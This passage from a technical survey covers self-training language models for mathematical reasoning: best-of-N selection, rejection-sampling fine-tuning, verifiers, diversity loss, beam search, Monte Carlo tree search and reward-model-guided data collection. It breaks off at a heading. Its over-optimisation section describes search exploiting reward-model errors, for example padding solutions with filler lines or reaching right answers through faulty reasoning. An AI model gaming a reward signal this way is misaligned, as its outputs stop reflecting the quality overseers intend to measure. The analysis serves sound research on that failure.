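which is 1.84 for N = 16 and 3.17 for N = 64. Many papers treated this as an exact value. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. The derivation assumes that no two samples tie, and ties can make the real shift much smaller. In their example a model gives one of two outputs with equal probability, and one has the higher reward. Best-of-N can at most make that output certain, a shift of ln 2, or 0.69, however large N becomes. An answer check is similar. Once all the probability lies on right solutions, the shift is ln(1/p), or 1.61 at p = 0.2, and further samples add nothing.

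Fine-tuning on the winners moves the policy model towards the best-of-N distribution. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) shows that minimising the ordinary fine-tuning loss on winners also minimises the KL divergence from the best-of-N distribution to the model. If training worked perfectly, the model would write in one attempt what used to take N. This form of the divergence penalises the model heavily for missing any kind of winning solution, which preserves variety but can spread the model's probability over too many outputs. In a summarisation experiment, adding the reverse divergence, which favours concentrating on likely winners, gave higher rewards.

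*An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) notes that one round of training on best-of-N samples can make the model only as good as best-of-N from its starting point. Repeated rounds can improve it further, because best-of-N applied to a best-of-N distribution equals best-of-N² from the original. Three perfect rounds with N = 4 are therefore equivalent to one with N = 64. Sessa and colleagues warn that too large an N leads to over-optimisation, and a few rounds with a modest N carry the same risk because they can be equivalent to one round with a very large N.

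### Rejection-sampling fine-tuning

In *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) measured how much training on selected solutions improves accuracy in practice, which the theory does not predict. They used Meta's LLaMA and LLaMA 2 models and no reward model. They fine-tuned each model on the human solutions in GSM8K, then used it to sample 100 solutions per training problem. They removed solutions with a wrong answer or a wrong calculation, and kept only one from each group with the same list of equations. They then fine-tuned the original pretrained model on the human solutions and the remaining sampled ones. The accuracies below are for a single answer to each GSM8K test problem.

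| Model | Human solutions only (%) | With sampled solutions (%) | Correct samples per problem | Distinct correct samples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA 7B | 35.9 | 41.7 | 53.3 | 5.25 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 41.6 | 47.5 | 60.8 | 5.19 |
| LLaMA 13B | 43.0 | 49.1 | 62.5 | 5.26 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 50.0 | 54.8 | 71.6 | 5.29 |
| LLaMA 33B | 54.6 | 54.5 | 88.7 | 2.78 |

The largest model wrote the most correct solutions, but training on them did not improve it. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, because the model had learned the training problems so well that it kept writing the same few solutions. Leaving the duplicates in the training set gave about the same accuracy as removing them, which also suggests that the number of distinct solutions matters rather than the total.

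Drawing more samples from one model is an inefficient way to get distinct solutions. LLaMA 7B produced 1.17 distinct solutions per problem from one sample and only 5.25 from a hundred. Pooling solutions from several models gave more than 12 per problem, and training on such a pool raised LLaMA 7B's accuracy to 49.3%. These counts overstate the variety, because they treat 3 + 4 and 4 + 3 as different.

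### Learning from the wrong solutions

Rejection sampling discards wrong solutions. In *V-STaR*, Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues (2024) used them to train a verifier, their term for a reward model that judges whole solutions. In each of three rounds, they sampled 16 solutions per problem and added the correct ones to the policy model's training set. They also paired correct and wrong solutions to the same problem and added the pairs to the verifier's training set. The verifier is a language model trained on these pairs with DPO, and its score for a solution is the probability it assigns to that text.

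At test time, V-STaR's verifier chose among 64 solutions. With LLaMA 2 and Code Llama models of 7 and 13 billion parameters, V-STaR beat earlier self-training and verification methods by 6 to 17 percentage points in mathematics and 4 to 12 in programming. The self-training methods answered only once, so part of that lead comes from having 64 attempts. In a fairer comparison, V-STaR also beat a verifier trained on the same number of samples collected in one round, probably because later rounds gave its verifier better solutions and subtler mistakes to learn from.

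To measure best-of-N accuracy without repeating the experiment many times, Hosseini and colleagues sort n solutions by score, best first, and set a_i to 1 if the i-th is right and 0 otherwise. The chance that the top-scored of N randomly drawn solutions is right is

$$\text{best-of-}N = \frac{1}{\binom{n}{N}}\sum_{i=1}^{n-N+1}\binom{n-i}{N-1}\,a_i$$

The binomial coefficient inside the sum counts the draws in which solution i has the highest score. If four solutions sorted by score are wrong, right, right and wrong, best-of-2 accuracy is (2 + 1)/6 = 50%, while pass@2 is 83%.

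A verifier trained with DPO also did better than an ORM trained on the same data. The ORM stopped helping on GSM8K beyond four candidates. Training adjusted only a small set of added parameters in both models, so full fine-tuning might narrow the difference. Combining the DPO verifier's scores with voting did not improve results further.

All these gains came at test time. Hosseini and colleagues also tried using the verifier to filter training data. They sampled 64 solutions per problem and trained the policy model on only the eight correct solutions that the verifier scored highest. They tried this on only one task, a set of basic Python problems, and saw no substantial improvement after three rounds.

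Wrong solutions can also be included in the policy model's own training examples. In *Beyond Rejection Sampling*, Deng, Tong and colleagues (2026) build examples from a wrong solution, followed by a prompt to reflect and then a correct solution. They report higher accuracy than with rejection sampling, especially on hard problems.

### What a reward model adds to an answer check

In *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*, Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024) tested directly whether an ORM improves the training data. They used expert iteration, another name for the self-training loop, with Llama 2 models on GSM8K. In each round, they sampled 96 solutions per problem, removed wrong ones and duplicates, and fine-tuned the pretrained model on the rest.

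Starting from models fine-tuned on human solutions, the loop reached 48% accuracy with 7 billion parameters and 53% with 13 billion, with or without an ORM. Without human solutions to start from, adding the ORM lowered accuracy slightly, from 31% to 28% for the smaller model and from 40% to 37% for the larger. The ORM did speed up the early rounds.

At test time, using an ORM to choose among 96 solutions raised the same 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 48% to 64%, compared with 55% for majority voting. Havrilla and colleagues suspect some of this lead arose because the ORM had learned from that model's own solutions. Still, it makes sense that an ORM helps more at test time than in training. It learns to predict the result of the answer check, so it is nearly redundant unless the correct answer is unknown. The researchers think a larger ORM might remove the harm in training but would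 not work better than checking against the known answers.

A reward model could still improve training data in other cases, most clearly when the problems have no known answers. However, the formula for clean data then applies in full, and hard problems are the worst affected.

A PRM could also remove false-positive trajectories, which reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Suppose that on a hard problem only half of the solutions with the right answer have sound reasoning. A PRM that accepts 90% of the sound solutions and 20% of the faulty ones would raise the sound share from 50% to 82%. It does far better here than at p = 0.05 because the answer check has already removed most of the bad solutions. An ORM is poorly suited to this because it was trained on answer-check labels.

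The remaining use is ranking correct solutions by quality, and the evidence for it is mixed. Hosseini and colleagues found no benefit. Zou and colleagues found that a strong PRM selected better training examples than random choice, but their PRMs chose among solutions to different problems, so part of the benefit may have come from the choice of problems.

### The skew towards easy problems

Sampling the same number of solutions for every problem produces more correct solutions to easy problems than to hard ones. With 16 attempts at each problem, one that the policy model solves 80% of the time yields about 13 correct solutions, while one that it solves 5% of the time yields fewer than one on average. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DART-Math*, found this skew in MetaMathQA, a widely used set of sampled solutions. Level 5 problems, the hardest, are the largest group in the MATH training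 set, but 51.1% of them had no sampled solution, and Level 5 accounted for only 10.5% of the samples.

Their remedy is to keep sampling until each problem has enough correct solutions. One version collects 40 for every problem. The other collects more for harder problems, up to 192, and measures difficulty by how often a sampling model fails. They compared both with equal sampling, using about 590,000 examples in each case, all written by a 7-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on MATH, in per cent, was:

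| Model fine-tuned | Equal sampling | Same number of correct solutions | More for harder problems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B | 38.7 | 43.5 | 45.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 39.7 | 45.3 | 46.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 53.1 | 54.9 | 56.1 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 53.0 | 52.9 | 53.6 |

The gains are large for the weaker general models but close to zero for DeepSeekMath, which had already seen a lot of mathematics in pretraining. Tong and colleagues suspect that such a model has little left to learn from these problems and needs new ones. Favouring hard problems also lowered scores on the easier GSM8K by up to 1.4 points.

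Ensuring that every hard problem had one solution did not help much on MATH, so the number of solutions matters as well as coverage. This is evidence against schemes that use less compute, such as the one in *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026), which gives each problem 2 attempts, then gives the unsolved ones 10 more and those still unsolved another 100. A problem solved once in the first two attempts gets no further attempts, even if that success was lucky.

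Collecting balanced data takes a lot of computation. Tong and colleagues drew about 150 million samples, which took 160 days on one A100 processor, though a tenth of that would have covered 90% of the problems. They also relied on the answer check alone. Where correct answers are rare, a larger share of them can be lucky, so heavy sampling of hard problems may bring in more false positives. Adding a PRM as an extra filter would probably help most on these problems.

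### Loss of diversity over rounds

Self-training can also narrow the range of solutions to a single problem. If the policy model uses some valid approach 1% of the time, 16 samples will miss it 85% of the time. Fine-tuning on those samples then makes the other approaches more likely, so the next round is even less likely to find the missed one. Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Biases in Post-Training*, proved a similar result for a simplified model of reasoning as steps through a tree. With enough training, both rejection sampling and common reinforcement-learning methods drive the probability of rare correct paths towards zero, so problems that only those paths solve become unsolvable. ORMs and PRMs favour the common paths too. Leaving out easy problems and penalising distance from the original model both help to preserve the rare paths. The researchers caution that their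 simplified model omits much of what happens in large language models.

Real models don't lose diversity immediately. Havrilla and colleagues found that the variety of calculations in their models' solutions grew over the first two rounds of expert iteration, then levelled off or fell slightly. Long training on a fixed set of human solutions reduced diversity more. Going from two passes over that set to four raised single-answer accuracy from 36% to 41% but cut pass@96 (the share of problems solved by at least one of 96 samples) from 76% to 72%, whereas expert iteration reached a pass@96 of 80%.

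One precaution is to restart training from the original model in each round, so that narrowing doesn't build up in the parameters. *AdaSTaR* (2025) lists STaR, ReST-EM and V-STaR among the methods that do this, while several later methods continue from the previous round's model. Havrilla and colleagues found that restarting was crucial for the best accuracy.

Reinforcement learning on checked answers also reduces the variety of solutions, possibly more than rejection-sampling fine-tuning does. *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (2026) compares the two on GSM8K. Among correct solutions, 51% of three-word sequences were distinct after rejection sampling and 44% after reinforcement learning, with two training runs per method. Pass@32 did not differ between the methods, so a stable pass@N doesn't prove that variety has survived. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports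 that one reinforcement-learning stage removed 37% of the base model's diversity on GSM8K, but that some supervised fine-tuning stages removed more.

Overtraining on solved problems may be a common cause of diversity loss. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) attributes the drop in pass@N at large N after reinforcement learning to this overtraining, and reports that shifting training away from solved problems raises pass@N. If the same holds for self-training, correcting the skew towards easy problems should also protect diversity.

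Variety helps most when each problem has several different solutions. In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026), models fine-tuned on several ways of reasoning about the same problem kept their coverage, while models whose training set varied only across problems still settled on a few ways of reasoning. But picking the most varied solutions from an existing collection may achieve little. In *Reasoning Path Divergence* (2025), doing so raised pass@16 by only 0.19 points over random choice, while using the same measure of variety to pick problems raised it by 1.12.

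Changing how the model samples has had a much larger effect. Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2026), in *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training*, used programming problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved at most twice in 64 attempts. They asked the model for several different approaches to a problem, either as a list or as branches of a tree, then had it write one solution for each. The training examples omit the instruction to follow a particular approach. The table shows pass@8 in per cent on similarly hard test problems, both for Cobalt, the source of the training problems, and as an average over two other benchmarks.

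| Training data | Cobalt | Other benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| Ordinary sampling, 4 per problem, correct only | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| Ordinary sampling, 64 per problem, correct only | 6.3 | 1.8 |
| Tree of approaches, 4 per problem, correct only | 14.1 | 6.7 |
| List of approaches, 4 per problem, correct only | 14.3 | 7.6 |
| List of approaches, 4 per problem, wrong only | 12.5 | 5.4 |

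Sixteen times as many ordinary samples helped much less than four deliberately different ones. Wrong solutions that took varied approaches even made better training data than correct solutions from ordinary sampling. So on problems this hard, the share of correct solutions is a poor guide to how useful the data will be. Gurung and colleagues did not test this finding in mathematics, and it may not hold there, because a wrong program may still use a sensible algorithm and fail on a detail. The gains also start from a very low base, as the best of these models solved about 4% of the hard Cobalt problems in a single attempt.

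## Beam search and Monte Carlo tree search

Beam search scores partial solutions and drops the weak ones early, which can save a lot of computation compared with best-of-N. Suppose a solution has six steps and the policy model gets each one right half the time. Only one full attempt in 64 is right, so the model writes 384 steps on average for each correct solution. If a perfect judge checked every step, the model could retry each one until it was right, which would take two tries per step on average, or 12 steps in total. But real process reward models (PRMs) make mistakes, and an early mistake can make the search discard its only correct partial solution.

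### Beam search step by step

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) uses a version of beam search with two settings, the number of candidates (N) and the number of continuations per surviving candidate (M).

1. Sample N first steps from the policy model.
2. Score each partial solution with the PRM.
3. Keep the N/M partial solutions with the highest scores.
4. Sample M next steps for each of them, which brings the number of candidates back to N.
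5. Repeat from the second step until the solutions end or the search reaches a limit, here 40 rounds.

The search produces N full solutions with about as much compute as sampling N solutions independently. Snell and colleagues then choose the answer by score-weighted voting.

The kennel problem shows how this works with N = 4 and M = 2. Three Shepherds each eat 5 kilograms of food a day and two bulldogs each eat 3, so the correct answer for a week is 147 kilograms. The table lists four possible first steps, with invented scores from an accurate PRM and a mistaken one.

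| First step | Accurate PRM | Mistaken PRM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Shepherds eat 3 × 5 = 15 kg a day | **0.90** | 0.55 |
| One Shepherd eats 5 × 7 = 35 kg a week | **0.50** | **0.70** |
| One dog of each breed eats 5 + 3 = 8 kg a day | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| The Shepherds eat 3 × 7 = 21 kg a day | 0.10 | **0.60** |

With the accurate PRM, the search keeps the first two steps and samples two continuations of each:

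| Partial solution | Score |
| --- | --- |
| 3 × 5 = 15; 2 × 3 = 6 | **0.95** |
| 3 × 5 = 15; 15 × 7 = 105 | **0.90** |
| 5 × 7 = 35; 35 × 3 = 105 | 0.80 |
| 5 × 7 = 35; 3 × 7 = 21 | 0.25 |

It keeps the top two, which lead to 147 by different routes. The third is also sound, but losing it does no harm here.

With the mistaken PRM, the search drops 3 × 5 = 15 in the first round, and accurate scores in later rounds can't restore it. Every later candidate starts from 35 or 21. Starting from 35 leads to 56 if the model then counts only one dog of each breed. Starting from 21 can lead to 21 × 7 = 147, which passes an answer check although the reasoning is wrong.

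Only the ranking matters, so a low score does not by itself eliminate a correct solution. In one example from Snell and colleagues, a correct solution to a geometry problem scored between 0.01 and 0.03 for five steps in a row, but the search kept it, presumably because the other candidates scored no better.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) keeps the branches that it isn't currently extending, so it can return to them. Each node of its tree is a partial solution with a visit count and an average value. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Test-time Compute Scaling*, describe a version that repeats four phases:

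1. Selection: start from the problem and keep moving to the child with the highest selection score, until reaching a node without children.
2. Expansion: sample several next steps from that node and add them to the tree.
3. Evaluation: finish the solution from a new node (a rollout) and score the result.
4. Backing up: add that score to the total of every node on the path and raise their visit counts by one.

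Some versions skip the rollout and use a value model, which estimates the chance of success directly from the partial solution.

The selection score of step a from node s is

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{n(s)}}{1+n(s,a)}$$

Q is the average value of the attempts that went through that step, P is the probability the policy model assigns to it, n(s) is the number of visits to the node, and n(s,a) is the number of visits to the child. The second term is large for likely steps with few visits, and the constant c sets how much the search explores.

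Suppose the tree for the kennel problem holds two first steps, both with P = 0.5, and c is 1. After nine visits the scores might be:

| First step | Average value | Visits | Selection score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 × 7 = 35 | 0.60 | 7 | 0.60 + 0.5 × 3/8 = 0.79 |
| 3 × 5 = 15 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.50 + 0.5 × 3/3 = 1.00 |

The search tries 3 × 5 = 15 again despite its lower average. If that attempt reaches 147 and scores 0.95, the step's average rises to 0.65, now the higher of the two. Beam search might have dropped the step permanently after the first round.

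The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives 16 to 128 rollouts and a depth of 8 to 20 steps as typical settings for mathematics. Methods differ in how they back up values from later steps to earlier ones. Averaging gives a good step a low value when the model often makes mistakes after it. Taking the maximum avoids this, but one overrated continuation can make a bad step look good. The finished tree can also supply training data, as in ReST-MCTS* and rStar-Math.

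The main drawback of MCTS compared with beam search is that it takes longer. Beam search can extend all its candidates at once, but each MCTS rollout depends on statistics from earlier ones. Rollouts can run in parallel if the search counts unfinished ones as visits, which steers other rollouts towards different branches. Kim and colleagues found that this shortened searches with little effect on accuracy.

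In their comparison, MCTS was slightly more accurate than beam search on MATH500 and generated fewer tokens. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 75.3% with MCTS and 72.9% with beam search, and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct scored 88.3% and 87.1%. The researchers chose the beam size to match MCTS's accuracy as closely as possible, so these differences don't measure how much better MCTS can be. On a busy server, MCTS even had shorter worst-case delays, because beam search's extra tokens held up other requests. The number of tokens matters more than the delay for collecting training data, since nobody is waiting for an answer.

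MCTS also needs a minimum token budget to be useful. In *Beyond Fixed Budgets*, Mahila, Maurya and colleagues (2026) gave one MCTS method 3,000 tokens per MATH500 problem. With Llama-3.1-8B, the method did not finish a single solution on 74% of the problems. With 10,000 tokens, that share fell to 31%. Until enough rollouts are complete, the value estimates are so noisy that the search explores almost at random.

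### Beam search against best-of-N

Snell and colleagues compared search methods on 500 MATH problems using PaLM 2-S*, a Google model, with budgets of up to 256 solutions per problem. They first tried a PRM trained on PRM800K, the human-labelled set, but even best-of-N easily exploited its errors. They suspect this happened because GPT-4 wrote the solutions in PRM800K, which differ from PaLM 2's. They therefore trained a new PRM on PaLM 2's own solutions, using soft labels from 16 rollouts per step.

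They also tested lookahead search, a variant of beam search. Before scoring a step, it extends the solution by up to k more steps, always taking the most likely continuation, and uses the PRM's score at the end as the score for the original step. This should give a better estimate of where the step leads, but it requires the compute of N × (k + 1) solutions instead of N.

Beam search was clearly better than best-of-N at small budgets, but its advantage shrank as the budget grew, and it often ended up worse. Lookahead search generally did worst for the same budget. The researchers treat lookahead search as representative of MCTS at test time, with the random exploration removed because the PRM is already trained. But that exploration lets MCTS return to a correct step that the PRM underrated, so lookahead search's poor performance is weak evidence against full MCTS.

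The averages hide large differences between easy and hard problems. Snell and colleagues sampled 2,048 solutions per problem and sorted the problems into five equal groups by how often PaLM 2-S* was right. On the two easiest groups, beam search got worse as its budget grew, while best-of-N did not. On the next two groups, beam search was consistently better than best-of-N. No method made much progress on the hardest group.

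Choosing the best method for each difficulty group gave about the same accuracy with 16 solutions per problem as best-of-N gave with 64. This comparison doesn't count the 2,048 samples used to measure difficulty, so a practical system would need a way to estimate difficulty with much less compute.

Hugging Face's *Scaling test-time compute with open models* (2024) reports a larger advantage for beam search with a much smaller model, Llama 3.2 1B. On MATH500, beam search with N = 4 matched best-of-N with N = 16, and beam search with N = 16 matched best-of-N with N = 256. But on easy problems with large budgets, beam search did worse than both best-of-N and plain majority voting.

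The size of the policy model may explain part of the difference. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Search guided at each step worked better than best-of-N for small models but worse for large ones. With the 72-billion-parameter model, best-of-N was the best method at every difficulty level. Large models make fewer mistakes that step-by-step selection could catch, so the PRM's own mistakes matter more.

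### Over-optimisation

Over-optimisation, the selection of solutions that the reward model overrates, becomes more likely as the budget grows, even with best-of-N. If one in every 200 solutions is wrong but gets a nearly perfect score, the chance of sampling at least one such solution is 2% with four samples and 72% with 256. Beam search is more prone to over-optimisation because it selects after every step. If the search keeps an overrated step, it samples M continuations from it, so the error can soon spread to every candidate.

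This also explains why more search can hurt on easy problems. The policy model is usually right on them already, so search can improve little, and a larger budget mainly finds more of the PRM's errors. On harder problems, correct steps are rare enough that the benefit of finding them outweighs the harm from these errors. Lookahead search optimises the PRM's score the most strongly, and Snell and colleagues give this as a reason for its poor results.

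They found two kinds of solution that suggest over-optimisation. In one, the search adds repetitive lines that contain no new information. For example, PaLM 2 correctly solved a problem about converting units, then added several lines such as "And we're done!", most of which scored about 0.9. Each line is true, so a PRM that only detects errors should not give it a low score. The other kind of solution is only one or two steps long. It has few places where the PRM could detect a mistake, which may be why it scores well.

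Liu and colleagues show how a preference for short solutions can lead to a wrong answer. The problem is to find the smallest positive multiple of 30 written only with the digits 0 and 2. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, searching with a PRM trained on fairly short solutions, reached 220, multiplied it by 3 and answered 660. The PRM gave that step a score of 0.87, although 660 contains a 6. With a PRM trained on longer solutions, the same model tried one number after another until it reached the correct answer, 2220. The correct solution took 2,419 tokens and the wrong one 890, but both received a final score of 0.81.

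The length of a step can also distort its score. In another of their examples, two solutions reached the same correct answer by the same reasoning. The final step of one was 31 tokens long and scored 0.68, while the final step of the other was 283 tokens long and scored 0.12.

An answer check on the training data would remove 660 but not the padded solution to the unit problem. A model fine-tuned on many such solutions would probably learn to add the same filler. Over-optimisation can therefore lower the quality of training data even when every answer in it is correct.

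### When the search loses every correct path

*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compares beam search with independent sampling for the same number of finished solutions, using Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B. The measure is coverage, the share of problems for which at least one finished solution is correct. The table shows the difference in coverage, in percentage points, for DeepSeekMath on MATH, with the search guided by a value model trained on final answers.

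| Finished solutions | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | +11.6 | +23.0 | +21.3 | +17.7 | +7.0 |
| 32 | −3.1 | −6.0 | −15.6 | −19.3 | −23.9 |

Beam search is far ahead with one finished solution, but with 32 it is behind at every level, and furthest behind on the hardest problems. It falls behind even though it used several times as much computation, sampling eight candidates per step for every solution it finished. When the researchers left Level 5 problems out of the training data, the gap at that level grew to 32.8 points. With a PRM trained on the Math-Shepherd data, the gaps on MATH were larger still.

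Most failures came from choosing the wrong candidates to keep. In beam searches that kept 8 of 64 candidates, 77% to 89% of failures included a step where the model had written at least one usable continuation but the search kept none. Yu and colleagues counted a partial solution as usable if any of 4 rollouts on GSM8K, or 16 on MATH, reached the right answer. Some rollouts probably recovered from faulty steps by luck, so the figures may overstate how many failures the value model caused.

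On hard problems, Snell and colleagues found beam search better than independent sampling even at large budgets. They measured the accuracy of one chosen answer, whereas these results measure coverage, which can explain the apparent contradiction. If independent sampling produces a correct solution but the reward model scores a wrong one higher, the problem counts as a success for coverage but not for accuracy.

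Coverage matters more for collecting data on problems with known answers, because checking the answers can find a single correct solution among 32. At large budgets, ordinary sampling may therefore yield training solutions for more problems than beam search does, even where beam search gives better answers at test time. The case for beam search is stronger when budgets are small or the answers are unknown.

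### Separate subtrees

Hugging Face noticed that beam search often filled all its places with continuations of a single high-scoring step. Its remedy, diverse verifier tree search (DVTS), divides the N candidates into N/M separate subtrees. Within each subtree, the search keeps only the best step, samples M continuations of it and again keeps the best, so a high score in one subtree can't displace a candidate in another.

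In the kennel example with the mistaken PRM, N = 4 and M = 2 give two subtrees. If 3 × 5 = 15 (0.55) is in the same subtree as 5 + 3 = 8 (0.40), DVTS keeps it, although two steps in the other subtree score higher. If it is in the same subtree as 5 × 7 = 35 (0.70), DVTS still discards it. DVTS therefore keeps the search varied but does not correct the PRM's ranking within a subtree.

With Llama 3.2 1B, beam search was better at small compute budgets and DVTS was better at large ones, mainly on easy and medium problems. Liu and colleagues similarly found that, for policy models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, DVTS did well on problems the model solved at least 10% of the time and beam search did better on harder ones.

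Merging similar branches can also keep near-copies from filling the search, but it can remove too many branches. Mahila and colleagues tested a method that permanently merges branches with similar meanings. With Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K, it ran out of branches on 1,308 of 1,319 problems, and accuracy was only 23.7%. A larger token budget did not help because there were no branches left to extend.

All of these methods still need a suitable PRM. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Liu and colleagues found that search with the Skywork and Qwen2.5-Math PRMs improved steadily as the budget grew. With the Math-Shepherd PRM and two others trained on similar data, search did worse than majority voting. Best-of-N usually worked better than search with these weaker PRMs because it uses their scores only once, at the end.

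### Scoring less often

Researchers usually score every step, partly for convenience, because a "step" is often just the text between two line breaks. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, found that over half of the changes in a PRM's score across two steps were smaller than 1% of its range. Their method scores only every g steps, so it is beam search when g = 1 and best-of-N when g equals the length of the solution.

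After each round of scoring, the search keeps B₁ partial solutions and extends each by g − 1 steps without branching. It then samples B₂ versions of the next step and scores them. For a solution of L steps, the approximate costs are

$$\text{steps written} = B_1(g-1+B_2)\frac{L}{g} \qquad\qquad \text{scores computed} = B_1B_2\frac{L}{g}$$

With B₁ = B₂ = 4 and L = 12, a search that scores every step generates 192 steps and computes 192 scores. With g = 3, it generates 96 steps and computes 64 scores. The saved compute can be used for more candidates or a larger PRM.

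How often to score depends on the policy model. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did best at g = 3, where it reached about 88% on MATH500 with roughly a quarter of the computation that beam search needed for 87.5%. The weaker Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct did best with scoring at every step. At very small budgets, frequent scoring was also safer for the stronger models. When Chen and colleagues adjusted g to the budget and the task, accuracy rose by up to 3.6% compared with best-of-N and 3.1% compared with beam search, and the search needed less than half the computation.

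### When theory favours beam search

The six-step example at the start assumed a perfect judge. He, Cheng and colleagues (2026) prove a related result without that assumption in *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning*. Their beam search works token by token and ranks partial solutions by the policy model's own probabilities, which it estimates by sampling. A reward model scores only the finished solutions.

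Let p_t be the probability that the policy model writes the correct token t, given that all earlier tokens are correct. The difficulty of that token is C_t = 1/p_t, and the difficulty of the whole solution is the product

$$\bar C = \prod_{t=1}^{L} \frac{1}{p_t}$$

The known guarantees for best-of-N require a number of samples that grows with this product. If every p_t is 0.8, the product is about 87 for 20 tokens and about 70,000 for 50. The guarantee for beam search depends on the hardest token, and the total number of samples it requires grows roughly with the cube of the length. Beam search therefore has the advantage when solutions are long or contain some unlikely tokens. Best-of-N may need fewer samples for short solutions made of likely tokens.

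Ordinary beam search can still fail when rare tokens appear in a sample by chance and look more probable than they are. He and colleagues construct a case in which such tokens push out the correct path at least half the time unless the number of samples per step exceeds C²/16, where C is the difficulty of each token. They propose discarding tokens that appear too rarely in the sample, which makes the number of samples needed per step grow almost in proportion to C instead of C². In simulations, this version had its largest advantage on problems that a single attempt solved only 1% of the time.

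The guarantee has two limits. Its bound on the error from the reward model's final choice still contains the product C̄, which more search does not reduce. The proof also assumes that, at every length, the correct beginning is more probable than any other beginning by a fixed margin per token. Without this assumption, a search that keeps one path can lose the correct one at least three-quarters of the time, however many samples it draws.

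The assumption implies that the correct token is always the most probable one, so a model that chose its most probable token at every step would already solve the problem. The most valuable problems for data collection are often those where the model's most likely solution is wrong, and the theorem gives no guarantee for them.

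## Turning search results into fine-tuning data

A finished search tree contains more than its best answer. It also holds solutions that failed, the points where they parted from the successful ones, and a record of how often each step led to success. Researchers take three kinds of training data from it:

- **Correct paths.** A path from the problem to the right answer is an ordinary trajectory for fine-tuning the policy model.
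- **Sibling steps.** Two steps that continue the same partial solution form a preference pair if one turned out better.
- **Node values.** The success record of a partial solution is a label for retraining the reward model.

Suppose a search on the kennel problem continues the correct first step, 3 × 5 = 15, in two ways. One continuation adds 2 × 3 = 6 for the bulldogs and ends in the right answer, 147. The other adds only 3 and ends in 126. The first path can go into the fine-tuning set. The two second steps form a pair that differs exactly where the mistake occurs. The step 3 × 5 = 15 gets a label showing that half of its continuations succeeded.

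Many pipelines use a reward model to guide the search, then keep only the solutions whose final answers are correct. This filter limits the damage from a poor reward model. If the model overrates a wrong step, the search wastes computation and may fail to solve the problem, but solutions with wrong answers don't enter the training set. False positives, which reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, still pass the filter, so some pipelines also use the search tree's values to choose among the solutions that pass.

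### A value that measures progress

For ReST-MCTS*, Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues wanted a process reward model (PRM) whose score also reflects how close a partial solution is to the answer. This score, called the value, starts at v₀ = 0 and changes with each step k:

$$v_k = \max(v_{k-1}+w_k,\;0) \qquad\qquad w_k = \frac{(1-v_{k-1})(1-2r_k)}{m_k+1}$$

Here r_k is the estimated chance that the step is wrong, and m_k is the number of steps still needed to reach the right answer. A step that is certainly right (r = 0) raises the value, and one that is certainly wrong (r = 1) lowers it. At r = 0.5 the value stays the same. For a problem that takes three steps, the values are:

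| Step | r | m | w | v |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct first step | 0 | 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Correct second step | 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Correct third step | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Wrong second step instead | 1 | 2 | −2/9 | 1/9 |

The wrong second step makes no progress, so m stays at 2 and the value falls from 1/3 to 1/9. A single value model learns to predict v from the problem and the steps so far, so the search doesn't need separate estimates of r and m.

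This model's training labels come from finished trees. A step counts as right if any path through it reaches the right answer, and m is the length of the shortest such path. These labels therefore share the main weakness of rollout labels, and counting steps can make it worse. In the kennel problem, the false positive 3 × 7 = 21, 21 × 7 = 147 takes two steps, so its first step gets a value of 1/2. The sound solution takes four, so its first step gets only 1/4. A value model trained on this tree would learn to score the faulty first step higher.

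### One round of ReST-MCTS*

The first value model needs training labels before the loop has produced any search trees. For science questions, Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues took about 11,500 reference solutions and gave step k of a K-step solution the value k/K. They also had a weak model write alternative steps and assumed they were all wrong. For mathematics, they built simple search trees on MATH training problems and checked the final answers. On held-out examples, the resulting model's predictions were within 0.1 of the target 69% of the time.

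Each round of self-training then has five steps:

1. Search: the policy model proposes steps, and the value model guides a Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) through them.
2. Prune: the pipeline removes branches that never reached a final answer.
3. Check: it compares the remaining answers with the known ones, by matching text or by asking a language model whether they are equivalent.
4. Relabel: it calculates new values for the nodes on or next to a correct path.
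5. Train: the policy model learns from the correct solutions, and the value model learns from the new values.

Before each expansion in the search, the policy model judges whether the solution is finished and, if not, writes advice that goes into the prompt for the next step. This resembles self-refinement, but the model doesn't rewrite earlier steps.

### How much ReST-MCTS* improved the models

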